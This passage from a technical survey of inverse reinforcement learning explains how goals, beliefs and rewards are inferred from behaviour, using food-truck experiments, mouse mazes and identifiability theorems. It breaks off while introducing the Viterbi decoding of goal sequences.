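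A stronger desire can offset a weaker belief. Suppose the cupboard is six steps away and each step lowers the person's utility by 1. If they want something worth $u$ and believe they will get it with probability $b$, the trip's expected utility is $bu-6$.

| What the person wants | Value $u$ | Believed chance $b$ | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits | 10 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Biscuits | 30 | 0.3 | 3 |
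| An empty shelf | 9 | 1 | 3 |

A Boltzmann agent with $\beta=1$ that chooses between going and staying put will go 95% of the time in all three cases, so an observer can't distinguish them even with unlimited observations of this choice, but can by also observing a different one. If there are biscuits in plain sight 20 steps away, the person's beliefs about the cupboard no longer matter, and only someone who values biscuits at 30 is likely to fetch them. Once the observer knows $u$, the trip to the cupboard is informative about $b$.

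### Hungry students and food trucks

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) tested whether people make this kind of joint inference. Participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus that Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit. There are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. In a typical clip, the student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck, but a building blocks his view of the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

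People concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, so the goal they inferred is a truck that doesn't appear in the clip. He walked past the Korean truck, which showed that he hoped for something better, and he turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so that wasn't what he was looking for.

The model treats the student's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. The student starts with a belief $b_0$, which gives a probability to each possible arrangement of trucks. At each step he updates it by Bayes' rule from what is in his line of sight, then picks an action with a Boltzmann policy. Leaving aside a small chance that he overlooks something in view, the observer computes

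$$p(b_0,r\mid\text{path})\;\propto\;p(b_0)\,p(r)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid x_t,b_t,r)$$

where $x_t$ is his position and $r$ holds the value of each truck to him. This is the earlier calculation for a goal and $\beta$, with an initial belief added to the list of unknowns. Baker and his co-workers allowed seven values for each truck, which makes 343 reward functions, and paired each with a grid of initial beliefs.

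After each clip, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the hidden spot before he set off. The model's predictions correlated at 0.90 with the desire ratings and at 0.76 with the belief ratings. For a version in which the student never updates his belief, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.39.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared the model with more alternatives. Their first experiment has the same number of clips and participants as the 2011 study, so it may be a new analysis of the same ratings rather than a replication. The second experiment reversed the problem. Participants knew which of three food carts the agent preferred, but had to infer where the carts were from his search. If he looked at the north spot, then the west one, and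 returned north to buy lunch, participants inferred that his favourite cart was in the west but closed. The table gives the correlations with people's judgements.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

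Assuming that the agent knows everything also makes the estimates of its desires worse, as in the cupboard problem. The evidence on beliefs is weaker, because the simple formula in the last row, which relies on cues such as whether the agent moved towards a spot, predicts people's belief ratings as well as the full model does. The formula has ten weights fitted to the ratings in the first experiment and 48 in the second, where it still did much worse. The high correlation for desires also comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of clip. Within a type, the model's predictions for individual clips were essentially unrelated to people's desire ratings.

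Beliefs are probably harder to infer because movement reveals them less directly. In the 2011 paper's example, a person's reach for a glass shows what they want, but no movement shows as clearly what they think is in it. As with the earlier animations, these scores measure only agreement with people's judgments.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends joint inference to a puzzle with locked doors and hidden objects. The observer infers the agent's goals, beliefs and plans together, then uses them to judge how true a statement about those beliefs is.

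### New information or a new goal?

An observer who ignores beliefs can mistake new information for a change of goal. The student in the clip first heads for the far parking spot and then for the Korean truck. A model with switching goals would split his walk into two segments with different rewards. In the food-truck model, his preferences stay the same and only his belief changes.

The same question arises in the mouse labyrinth, where a mouse that leaves the port after drinking may have stopped wanting water, or may still want it and know that the port has shut. Ke and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward depend on recent locations, but a model with beliefs could explain the same behaviour with a constant desire for water. The belief-based methods here, however, all keep the reward fixed for the whole record. An observer of a real animal would ideally let both beliefs and reward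 change, but this would allow many more explanations of each turn.

### Rational agents with a wrong model of the world

The student is wrong about where the trucks are, but he understands how the campus works. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) considers an agent that is wrong about the rules of its environment. The method assumes that the agent does what is best according to its own model of the world. The experimenter knows the true parameters of the environment, $\phi$. The parameter values the agent assumes, together with its rewards and costs, make up $\theta$. The observer looks for the $\theta$ that best explains the agent's actions.

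The test is a foraging task with two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The agent can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. It gains 1 unit of reward for food and loses 0.3 for each press and 0.2 for each step of travel. In the simulation, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1.

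Such a mistake can look like a preference. Leaving the coloured light aside, suppose the agent has just emptied the first box. Two steps later, the true probability that the box contains food is 0.27, so a press loses 0.03 on average. The agent thinks the probability is 0.34 and expects to gain 0.04. If it presses, an observer who assumes the agent knows the true rates might conclude that pressing costs it less than 0.3.

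Longer waits help to separate the two explanations. A lower cost makes the agent keener to press after any delay. The wrong rates make it too hopeful at first, but too pessimistic from the ninth step onwards because it also overestimates how often food disappears. The observer therefore needs to see the agent act after many different delays, but an agent that keeps pressing early may rarely wait long enough.

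Wu and colleagues fit $\theta$ with EM. They divide the agent's belief about each box into a limited number of levels and use these levels as the hidden states in a forward-backward pass, as other methods do with goals. The E step computes the probability of each belief at each time, and the M step adjusts the assumed rates and the costs by gradient ascent. Wu and colleagues report that this recovered the simulated agent's internal model and rewards. Their observer sees the same coloured lights as the agent, which makes the agent's beliefs much easier to follow.

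### When the observer can't see what the agent saw

An experimenter can't record the noise in an animal's senses, so *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) treats the agent's observations as hidden too. Its two-stage method also handles continuous positions and movements, for which a grid of beliefs would be too large.

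First, they train one pair of neural networks to act well for every value of $\theta$ in a chosen range. Each training episode uses a new random $\theta$, which the networks receive as an input. The simulated agent tracks its surroundings with an extended Kalman filter, which summarises its belief as a best guess and a measure of uncertainty. This stage is slow, but afterwards the observer can get the policy for any $\theta$ in the range without solving a new planning problem.

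The second stage fits $\theta$ to the recorded behaviour:

1. Start with a guess for $\theta$.
2. Sample several sequences of observations that the agent might have had, given the record and the current $\theta$, and compute the beliefs each would have produced.
3. Change $\theta$ to increase the average log-probability of the record together with these sampled observations and beliefs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\theta$ settles.

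This is EM with a sampled E step. Sampling matters because the best action in this model depends only on the agent's belief and $\theta$. If the agent does two different things in the same place, the difference can be due to different sensory observations, whereas in a Boltzmann model one of the actions would count as a mistake.

An earlier preprint with the same title, by Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), simplifies step 2 by using only the most probable observation at each moment, which is normally a reading with no noise. This is faster, but it doesn't account for the possibility that a bad reading misled the agent.

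In the preprint, Daptardar and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents "catching fireflies", a virtual-reality task from neuroscience. A target flashes briefly, and the agent has to steer to it and stop close by, with only noisy information about its own movement. In a one-dimensional version, the unknowns were how far the agent thought each action moved it and how much random error it expected. The true values were inside the 95% confidence intervals in almost all cases. In two dimensions, with separate parameters for forward movement and turning, they again recovered the parameters to within the uncertainty of the data. For the example agent they plotted, the estimated beliefs closely followed the real ones.

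Kwon and colleagues likewise report that their full method recovers the true model of rational agents. The reviewers praised the method in NeurIPS's meta-review (2020) but named the experiments as the paper's one important weakness. The simulated agents belonged to the family of models that the observer was searching, so these tests can't show what happens when an animal falls outside that family. The method would still return the best-fitting rational agent. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) applies inverse rational control to the wider question of understanding an internal model from behaviour and neural activity. Neural recordings might eventually provide an independent check on the inferred beliefs.

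### Needing the light or liking it

An agent may also act to improve its beliefs. Suppose someone in a dark room has to reach a particular spot and first walks to the only lamp. They may need the light to work out where they are, or they may just like being near the lamp.

Straub, Schultheis and colleagues simulated this case in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (2023). Their agent measured its position with an error that grew with its distance from the light. The error's standard deviation was 1 metre when the agent was 5 metres from the light, and 10 centimetres when it was half a metre away. The agent had no preference for being near the light, but still went there before heading to the target. From 100 such trajectories, their method estimated both the measurement error and the preference for the light (zero) close to their true values.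 A maximum causal entropy baseline with no model of the agent's perception found the right target, but wrongly inferred from the detour that the agent wanted to be in that part of the room.

The method has to track the agent's belief without observing it. The agent's next position can be predicted from its present position and belief together, but not from its position alone, because the belief depends on everything the agent has sensed so far. Straub and colleagues therefore keep a normal distribution over what the agent currently believes. At each step they use it to predict the agent's next position, score $\theta$ by how probable the actual position was, and then update the distribution. They approximate the dynamics as linear around the recorded path, which makes these calculations exact and fast. The observer doesn't need a record of the agent's control signals, such as muscle activations,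 which experimenters often can't measure.

They also tested the method on four simulated tasks, using 100 random parameter sets per task and 50 trajectories per set. The four unknowns were the penalty for effort, the penalty for moving at the end, and the noise in the agent's movements and in its senses. The table gives the median relative error, so 0.11 means half of the estimates were within 11% of the true value.

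| Task | Straub and colleagues | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The baseline had to use estimated control signals, but even with the true signals it estimated the noise badly in the reaching task. The comparison is therefore good evidence for modelling perception explicitly, at least when the observer knows the form of the costs and the noise. The method is likely to fail when a belief has two peaks, for example when the person in the dark room thinks they are by one of two doors. Straub and colleagues also doubt that it would scale to many parameters, partly because more combinations of parameters would then explain the same behaviour.

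### Beliefs about what actions do

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the whole transition function as unknown. They distinguish the true probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ from the ones the agent believes, $P_A(s'\mid s,a)$, and estimate both along with the reward. Only $P_A$ and the reward affect the agent's choices, while $P$ determines what happens next. The method uses gradient ascent on the log-probability of the observed actions and their results.

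The agent's choices can reveal what it expects from actions it never takes. In one test, a simulated agent crosses a map based on satellite images. A move succeeds 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Ten steps therefore take about 12 or 13 attempts in the open and 33 in the forest, ignoring slips in other directions, so the agent often goes around the forest. An observer with few recorded moves through the forest can't measure how hard it is to cross, but can infer from the detours that the agent expects difficulty. This inference works only if some other evidence limits how much the agent might dislike forests for their own sake. In the test, the reward could depend only on the brightness of the image and on whether the agent had reached its goal.

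With few demonstrations, Herman and colleagues recovered the policy and the transition probabilities more accurately than two methods that estimated the transitions first. Their estimates also predicted behaviour better on a second map. But they assumed in these experiments that the agent's beliefs were correct ($P_A=P$), so every recorded outcome was evidence about the agent's beliefs as well as about the world. The results show the benefit of estimating rewards and dynamics together, but they don't show that the method can detect a mistaken belief.

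Inferring an agent's beliefs about dynamics from its behaviour is slow if each change to the believed dynamics requires solving a new planning problem. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) avoid this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* by fitting a neural network for the $Q$-values directly to the agent's actions and penalising it wherever these values violate the Bellman equation. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) note that this approach doesn't extend easily to continuous actions, and that the method of Kwon and colleagues needs a known family of tasks to train on.

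Wei and colleagues address a further problem, which is that a reward and an optimistic belief can explain the same action. A driver may take a road because they like it or because they wrongly think it is fast. Their solution is a prior on how accurate the agent's model is. They choose the reward and the believed dynamics $\hat P$ to maximize the average over the data of

$$\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$$

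The first term measures how well the model explains the agent's actions. The second measures how well the agent's supposed beliefs predict what happened, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. When $\lambda$ is near zero, these beliefs can be almost anything that makes the agent's actions look sensible, while a large $\lambda$ requires them to agree with the recorded outcomes.

A 5×5 gridworld shows the effect. The agent travelled to the top right corner. The reward was expressed as the probability that each square was the target, so the correct value for that corner was 1. With $\lambda=0.001$, the estimate for the corner was 0.21, and the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate was 0.43, most of the remaining probability was on nearby squares, and the inferred beliefs included fewer impossible moves. Raising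 $\lambda$ to 10 reduced these moves further, but the estimate was 0.41. Estimating the dynamics first and the reward afterwards gave 0.36.

A large $\lambda$ also makes the resulting policy more robust. When the believed dynamics are accurate on the recorded data, the first term is roughly the reward the expert collected minus the value the model agent expects to achieve, so lowering this expected value improves the fit. The data constrain the believed dynamics in situations the expert visited, so fitting lowers the expected value mainly in situations outside the data. A policy trained on these pessimistic dynamics avoids unfamiliar states, where an ordinary model might wrongly predict high rewards.

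Wei and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, with ten expert trajectories and three datasets of other movements for each robot. One of their two algorithms scored best in six of the nine combinations of robot and dataset, and the algorithms came very close to the best score in two more. They were clearly behind in the remaining one, where the data covered little of the expert's behaviour and the pessimism may have been excessive.

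These scores measure the reward the learned policy earned, not whether the inferred beliefs matched the expert's. The robustness also depends on assuming that the expert understands the environment well. An observer who uses a large $\lambda$ for a seriously mistaken agent has to explain the mistake through the reward, just as an observer who assumes that the person knows the cupboard is empty has to conclude that they wanted an empty shelf. Wei and colleagues leave choosing a suitable prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

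## What behaviour alone cannot settle

With unlimited recordings of a mouse in one maze, an observer would know how often the mouse makes each turn in each situation, but might still not know what it wants. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible answer, and most models of goals and policies are not identifiable. Some of the remaining ambiguity concerns only names and units. At worst, the observer can't tell whether the agent is trying to reach something or avoid it.

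### Names, constants and units

Without labelled data, the names of the goals are interchangeable, as in BTIL. Three goals have six equivalent labellings, and five have 120. This is harmless if researchers match the labels before scoring or comparing models.

Adding a constant to every reward is nearly as harmless. With $\gamma=0.9$, an extra 1 per step adds $1/(1-0.9)=10$ to the value of every action, which leaves a Boltzmann policy unchanged. But the constant can change behaviour in a task that ends. In the corridor, where the reward is $-1$ per step, adding 2 would give the agent a reward of 1 per step until it arrived, so it would do better never to arrive. If each goal has its own reward function, a different constant can be added to each, so an observer can't conclude from the reward maps that a mouse enjoys seeking water more than going home.

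Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ also leaves behaviour unchanged, so the observer could estimate $\beta$ in the corridor only because the penalty for each step was fixed at 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that assuming the wrong positive $\beta$ still gives a reward that ranks all policies correctly. But the wrong $\beta$ rescales the reward, which affects comparisons between agents, as with the driving rewards that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues averaged.

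### Rewards that cancel out

Potential-based shaping changes the reward map itself. It adds a term that depends on an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ for each state:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Let $\Phi$ be 10 at one junction of the maze and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma=0.9$. The mouse now gains 9 for entering the junction and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces that loss to 9, so the two cancel. The mouse behaves exactly as before, but a researcher who looks at the reward map will see a large prize at the junction.

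Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom this leaves. For a maximum causal entropy agent with a known $\beta$, the observer can choose any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward then produces the observed policy:

$$r(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

That is one free number per state, or 127 for each goal in the labyrinth.

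*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies the changes to a reward function that can't be detected from different kinds of data. If rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, two kinds of change leave a Boltzmann policy the same. One is shaping, and the other is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average the same, which includes giving any reward at all to outcomes that never happen. Many more reward functions fit the behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much. An agent's mistakes therefore help us infer the difference in value between actions. If a Boltzmann agent with $\beta=1$ chooses left over right 88% of the time, we can infer that left is worth 2 more than right, but we couldn't infer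 the size of the difference from an optimal agent that always chose left.

None of this matters if the observer only wants to plan in the same maze, but it can matter a great deal in a new one. Suppose the inferred reward gives 9 for taking the corridor to the junction, and the corridor is then blocked, so that trying to take it leaves the mouse where it is. A planner using this reward could collect 9 per step by pushing at the wall forever, for a total value of 90. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on outcomes, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can give actions any value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ. This weakens the usual argument for inferring rewards, which is that they transfer better than policies.

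### One goal or several?

At one junction, mice seeking water turn left 90% of the time and mice going home turn left 20% of the time. If half the trips are for water, mice turn left 55% of the time overall. A single reward that makes left worth 0.20 more than right gives the same figure.

One goal with a complicated reward can produce the same behaviour as several simple goals, even over repeated visits. Repeated visits do help to distinguish several goals from one goal without memory. If a mouse keeps its goal and passes the junction twice, it turns left both times with probability $0.5\times0.81+0.5\times0.04=0.425$, compared with 0.303 for a mouse with one goal and no memory. But a single reward can also depend on the previous turn. If it makes the mouse turn left 77% of the time after a left turn and 28% after a right turn, every pair of turns has the same probability as it does with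 two goals. More generally, a reward that can be set freely for every action in every state can reproduce any table of action probabilities, as in HIQL, and the state can include recent history, as in SWIRL.

Sheng and colleagues suggest from PRISM's held-out scores that animals and artificial agents really switch between discrete goals. The scores are better evidence that switching describes their behaviour efficiently, because with enough data, a single reward with a long enough memory could predict the same behaviour.

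An observer who assumes a few goals with simple policies can often recover them. In the earlier example, mice turn left at a junction six times in ten, and each mouse might pass that junction several times on a trip with a fixed goal.

| Explanation | Left once | Left twice in two passes | Left three times in three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water on 50% of trips; left turns 90% for water, 30% for home | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
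| Water on 80% of trips; left turns 75% for water, 0% for home | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| One goal; left turns 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Two passes rule out the single goal, but separating the first two explanations takes three. The economists Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) proved conditions of this kind for people with hidden types. In a simple case, three periods of choices are enough to recover each type's action probabilities, provided that the observed circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough. These probabilities still determine the reward only up to shaping.

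Rewards that change over time are harder, because the reward can take a different value in every state at every step, which gives 63,500 unknowns for 500 steps in the labyrinth. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation that switches between constant rewards the fewest times. Their algorithm starts at the last step and extends one constant reward backwards for as long as it can explain the policy, then starts another. They prove that this finds the minimum number of switches in polynomial time. They also use an approximation to look for rewards built from as few shared maps as possible.

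The minimum is only a lower bound on how often the agent changed its goal. The method also needs the policy at each time step, so the observer must have many demonstrations in which the changes happen on the same schedule. The method is therefore better suited to a trained task than to a mouse wandering for seven hours.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can identify the reward up to a constant. With $\gamma=0.5$, the mouse still gains 9 for entering the junction, but the discounted loss for leaving shrinks to 5, so each visit is worth 4. An agent with the shaped reward would now make detours to the junction, unlike an agent with the original reward, so their behaviour would distinguish the two rewards.

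The two cases have to differ enough for the observer to tell them apart. With $\gamma=0.89$ instead of 0.5, a visit is worth only 0.1, and the observer would need much more data to notice. An experimenter can't set a mouse's discount factor, so changing the maze is more practical, but not every change helps. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that two environments still fail to identify the reward if shaping can produce the same altered reward in both. For example, rebuilding the east wing would not rule out the false prize at a junction deep in the west wing.

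A known deadline can also help identify the reward. At the last step the agent has no future to plan for, so its choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known final payoff. Earlier choices also depend on the value of later states. Cao and colleagues show that this identifies a reward that doesn't change over time, up to an added constant, if the agent can reach every state and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

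An observer who can design the environments may not need many. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states, so doubling the states adds a fixed number of environments.

Economists can often observe behaviour in only one environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark's car market, where taxes on new cars had long been high and had varied little. The researchers estimated consumers' preferences under the existing taxes, then predicted what would happen under different ones. Without data from a second tax regime, researchers in such a study have to rely partly on assumptions about the form of the preferences.

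### Planner and reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy, and ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced the observed policy.

Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. For a mouse that always turns left at a junction, the possible pairs include:

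- a planner that ignores rewards, and a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for turning left;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of $-1$ for turning left.

More generally, if planner $p$ with reward $R$ fits the policy, so does $-R$ paired with an anti-rational planner, which treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. The Boltzmann policy has this ambiguity because negating both the rewards and $\beta$ leaves every action probability unchanged, just as doubling one and halving the other does. Researchers avoid the sign ambiguity by assuming that $\beta$ is positive.

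Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the anti-rational planner with $-R$ will match the agent there too. As a result, if the agent's reward could be anything, then whatever an assistant does to serve it, there is some reward for which the assistant's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and argue in three steps:

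1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the list above, so those pairs are close to the minimum length.
3. A pair that matches human judgements about rationality has to specify much more, such as how far an irrelevant number distorts what someone will pay for chocolate and why it distorts the price of wine less. It is therefore probably longer.

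The first two steps are proved for any programming language whose basic operations are short. The third is a conjecture, supported by evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

The argument depends heavily on the conjecture. A typical simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit. If the true pair were the shortest and the pair that ignores rewards were 50 bits longer, the true pair would be about $10^{15}$ times as probable, even though both are "close to the minimum". The sign-reversed pair is harder to rule out, since it may need only a couple of extra minus signs, or none if "lowest" is as easy to write as "highest". If it were five bits longer than the true pair, an observer would still give about a 3% probability to a reward that is wrong about everything. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

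The theorem also places no restrictions on the planner. If we instead assume that the agent plans perfectly but don't know its beliefs, a similar ambiguity remains. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system in their framework acts optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial.

### What the replies restore

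The usual reply is to assume that the agent is roughly rational. This fixes the sign of the reward and lets the observer use the earlier identification results, but it also leads the observer to mistake systematic errors for preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a short-sighted agent that goes to a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann agent concludes that the two rewards are about equally good. In their simulations, using the wrong model of the agent reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward far more than the irrationality itself did.

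Another reply is to learn the agent's biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner and searched for rewards that would make the network produce the observed behaviour. They simulated 12 demonstrators in 14×14 gridworlds. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. The researchers gave the method 8,000 demonstrations and assumed that a demonstrator has the same bias in all of them.

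One version received the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations. Another received no true rewards, but began with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the inferred rewards together. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the share of actions predicted correctly in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls.

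| Approach | Reward earned, all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learn both from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |

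The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without any assumption about rationality, the method predicted actions best but recovered almost nothing of what the demonstrator wanted. A high predictive score therefore does not guarantee a correct reward, even in new test environments.

Known goals or a near-optimal start restore most of the reward. Shah and colleagues are less optimistic because they found that a neural-network planner's errors far outweighed the benefit of learning a bias. Their results support this for the six demonstrators without random noise, where an exact planner that assumed no bias averaged 96% and the network trained on known rewards averaged 87%. For the six noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner averaged 48% and the network 92%. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

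Partial labels have a similar but smaller effect. If an experimenter knows that a mouse is seeking water on some trips, those trips show how the mouse behaves when it wants water. That rules out an anti-rational planner, as long as the mouse plans the same way on the unlabelled trips. A label doesn't show how much the mouse values the water, and a label based on a person's judgement depends on that person's assumptions about what counts as a reasonable way to get it.

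Interventions are most useful for distinguishing rewards when the planner is held fixed. Shehab and colleagues note that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Giving it access to a third place, C, would help, since an agent that only dislikes A should be as willing to go to C as to B. Asking the agent to compare short stretches of behaviour can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann noise of known $\beta$ would determine the reward of every possible transition, removing even the ambiguity due to reward shaping. But the agent's answers are also behaviour, so the observer still has to assume that the agent tends to pick what it prefers.

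Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking inside the agent. For example, Alice holds strong cards in a poker game and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confident manner as a sign that he has the better hand. If her decision procedure calculates her chance of winning from her cards and calls when it is high, she probably wants the money. Her action alone doesn't provide this information, but to use it the observer has to know what the internal variables stand for, which is much harder for a brain than for a labelled program.

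### When the policy model is slightly wrong

Every practical method assumes a model of the agent that will be at least slightly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations, they construct an agent that is almost indistinguishable from the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, since the agent differs from the model only around the exact actions the observer recorded.

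They also prove that if the log-probability of each action curves downwards strongly enough as the reward parameters vary, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most proportional to the average KL divergence between the true and assumed policies. They then bound this divergence for the case where the assumed discount factor is wrong. This second bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between $-1$ and 1, a true $\gamma$ of 0.89 and an assumed one of 0.9, it allows a divergence of 7.3, whereas assuming that the agent picks uniformly among the four actions would give a divergence of at most 1.4.

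The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated agents that were short-sighted, misjudged their environment or were still learning, and also built a policy from ten people's attempts at a lunar-landing game. The error in the inferred reward shrank without sudden jumps as the assumed model approached the true policy. But each experiment inferred only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little scope for different rewards to produce similar behaviour.

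Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and reach a much bleaker conclusion. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the distance can be at least 0.5, which means the rewards are nearly unrelated. Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging.

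Shaping explains the result for discount factors. Suppose $\Phi$ is 1,000 at the junction and an observer assumes $\gamma=0.9$. Shaping then adds 900 for entering the junction and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The observer discounts the loss to 900, so the two cancel and the shaped reward fits the behaviour as well as the unshaped one. If the agent's true $\gamma$ is 0.89, the discounted loss is only 890 and each visit is worth 10, which could easily outweigh a drop of water.

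Both results can hold because they cover different sets of rewards. An observer who assumes that the goal is a single place with an unknown value excludes the huge cancelling rewards, and can probably tolerate a slightly wrong $\gamma$. If the observer instead allows each action in each state to have any reward, the data alone do not rule those rewards out. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would avoid this particular mistake, but its result would then depend on that bias as well as on the agent's behaviour.

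## Measuring policy alignment and state decoding

Even when an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its reward, researchers can test whether a method has recovered the agent's policy for each goal (policy alignment) and whether it has identified the agent's goal at each step (state decoding). A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### The distance between two policies

Seo and Unhelkar measure policy alignment in their BTIL experiments with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. For two sets of action probabilities $p$ and $q$ with average $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$,

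$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

This is zero when the two match and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, when they never choose the same action. Unlike the KL divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of $p$ and $q$, and it stays finite when one policy never takes an action that the other sometimes does. The overall score is a weighted average over states and goals:

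$$D=\sum_{s,z} w(s,z)\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s,z),\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s,z)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the true policy, $\hat\pi$ is the recovered one, and $w(s,z)$ is the share of training steps with state $s$ and goal $z$. Computing $D$ requires the true policy, so it is only possible for simulated agents.

The weights can hide errors that matter. At the junction, mice seeking water turn left 90% of the time and mice going home do so 20% of the time. Suppose a method recovers these as 80% and 50%. The two divergences are 0.010 and 0.051. If nine in ten visits are by mice seeking water, the weighted score is 0.014, which looks nearly perfect. But a right turn is 8 times as probable for a mouse going home as for one seeking water, and the recovered policies make it only 2.5 times as probable. An observer who infers the goal from the recovered policies will be much less sure than the evidence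 warrants.

### Decoding a sequence of goals

The usual score for state decoding is the normalised Hamming distance, which is the share of steps with the wrong goal:

$$H=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat z_t\neq z_t]$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the decoded goal and $z_t$ the true one. Segmentation accuracy, which Ke and colleagues report for SWIRL, is $1-H$.

To get $\hat z$, both teams look for the most probable sequence of goals with the Viterbi algorithm. This resembles the forward pass of EM, but keeps only the best previous goal instead of summing over all of them:

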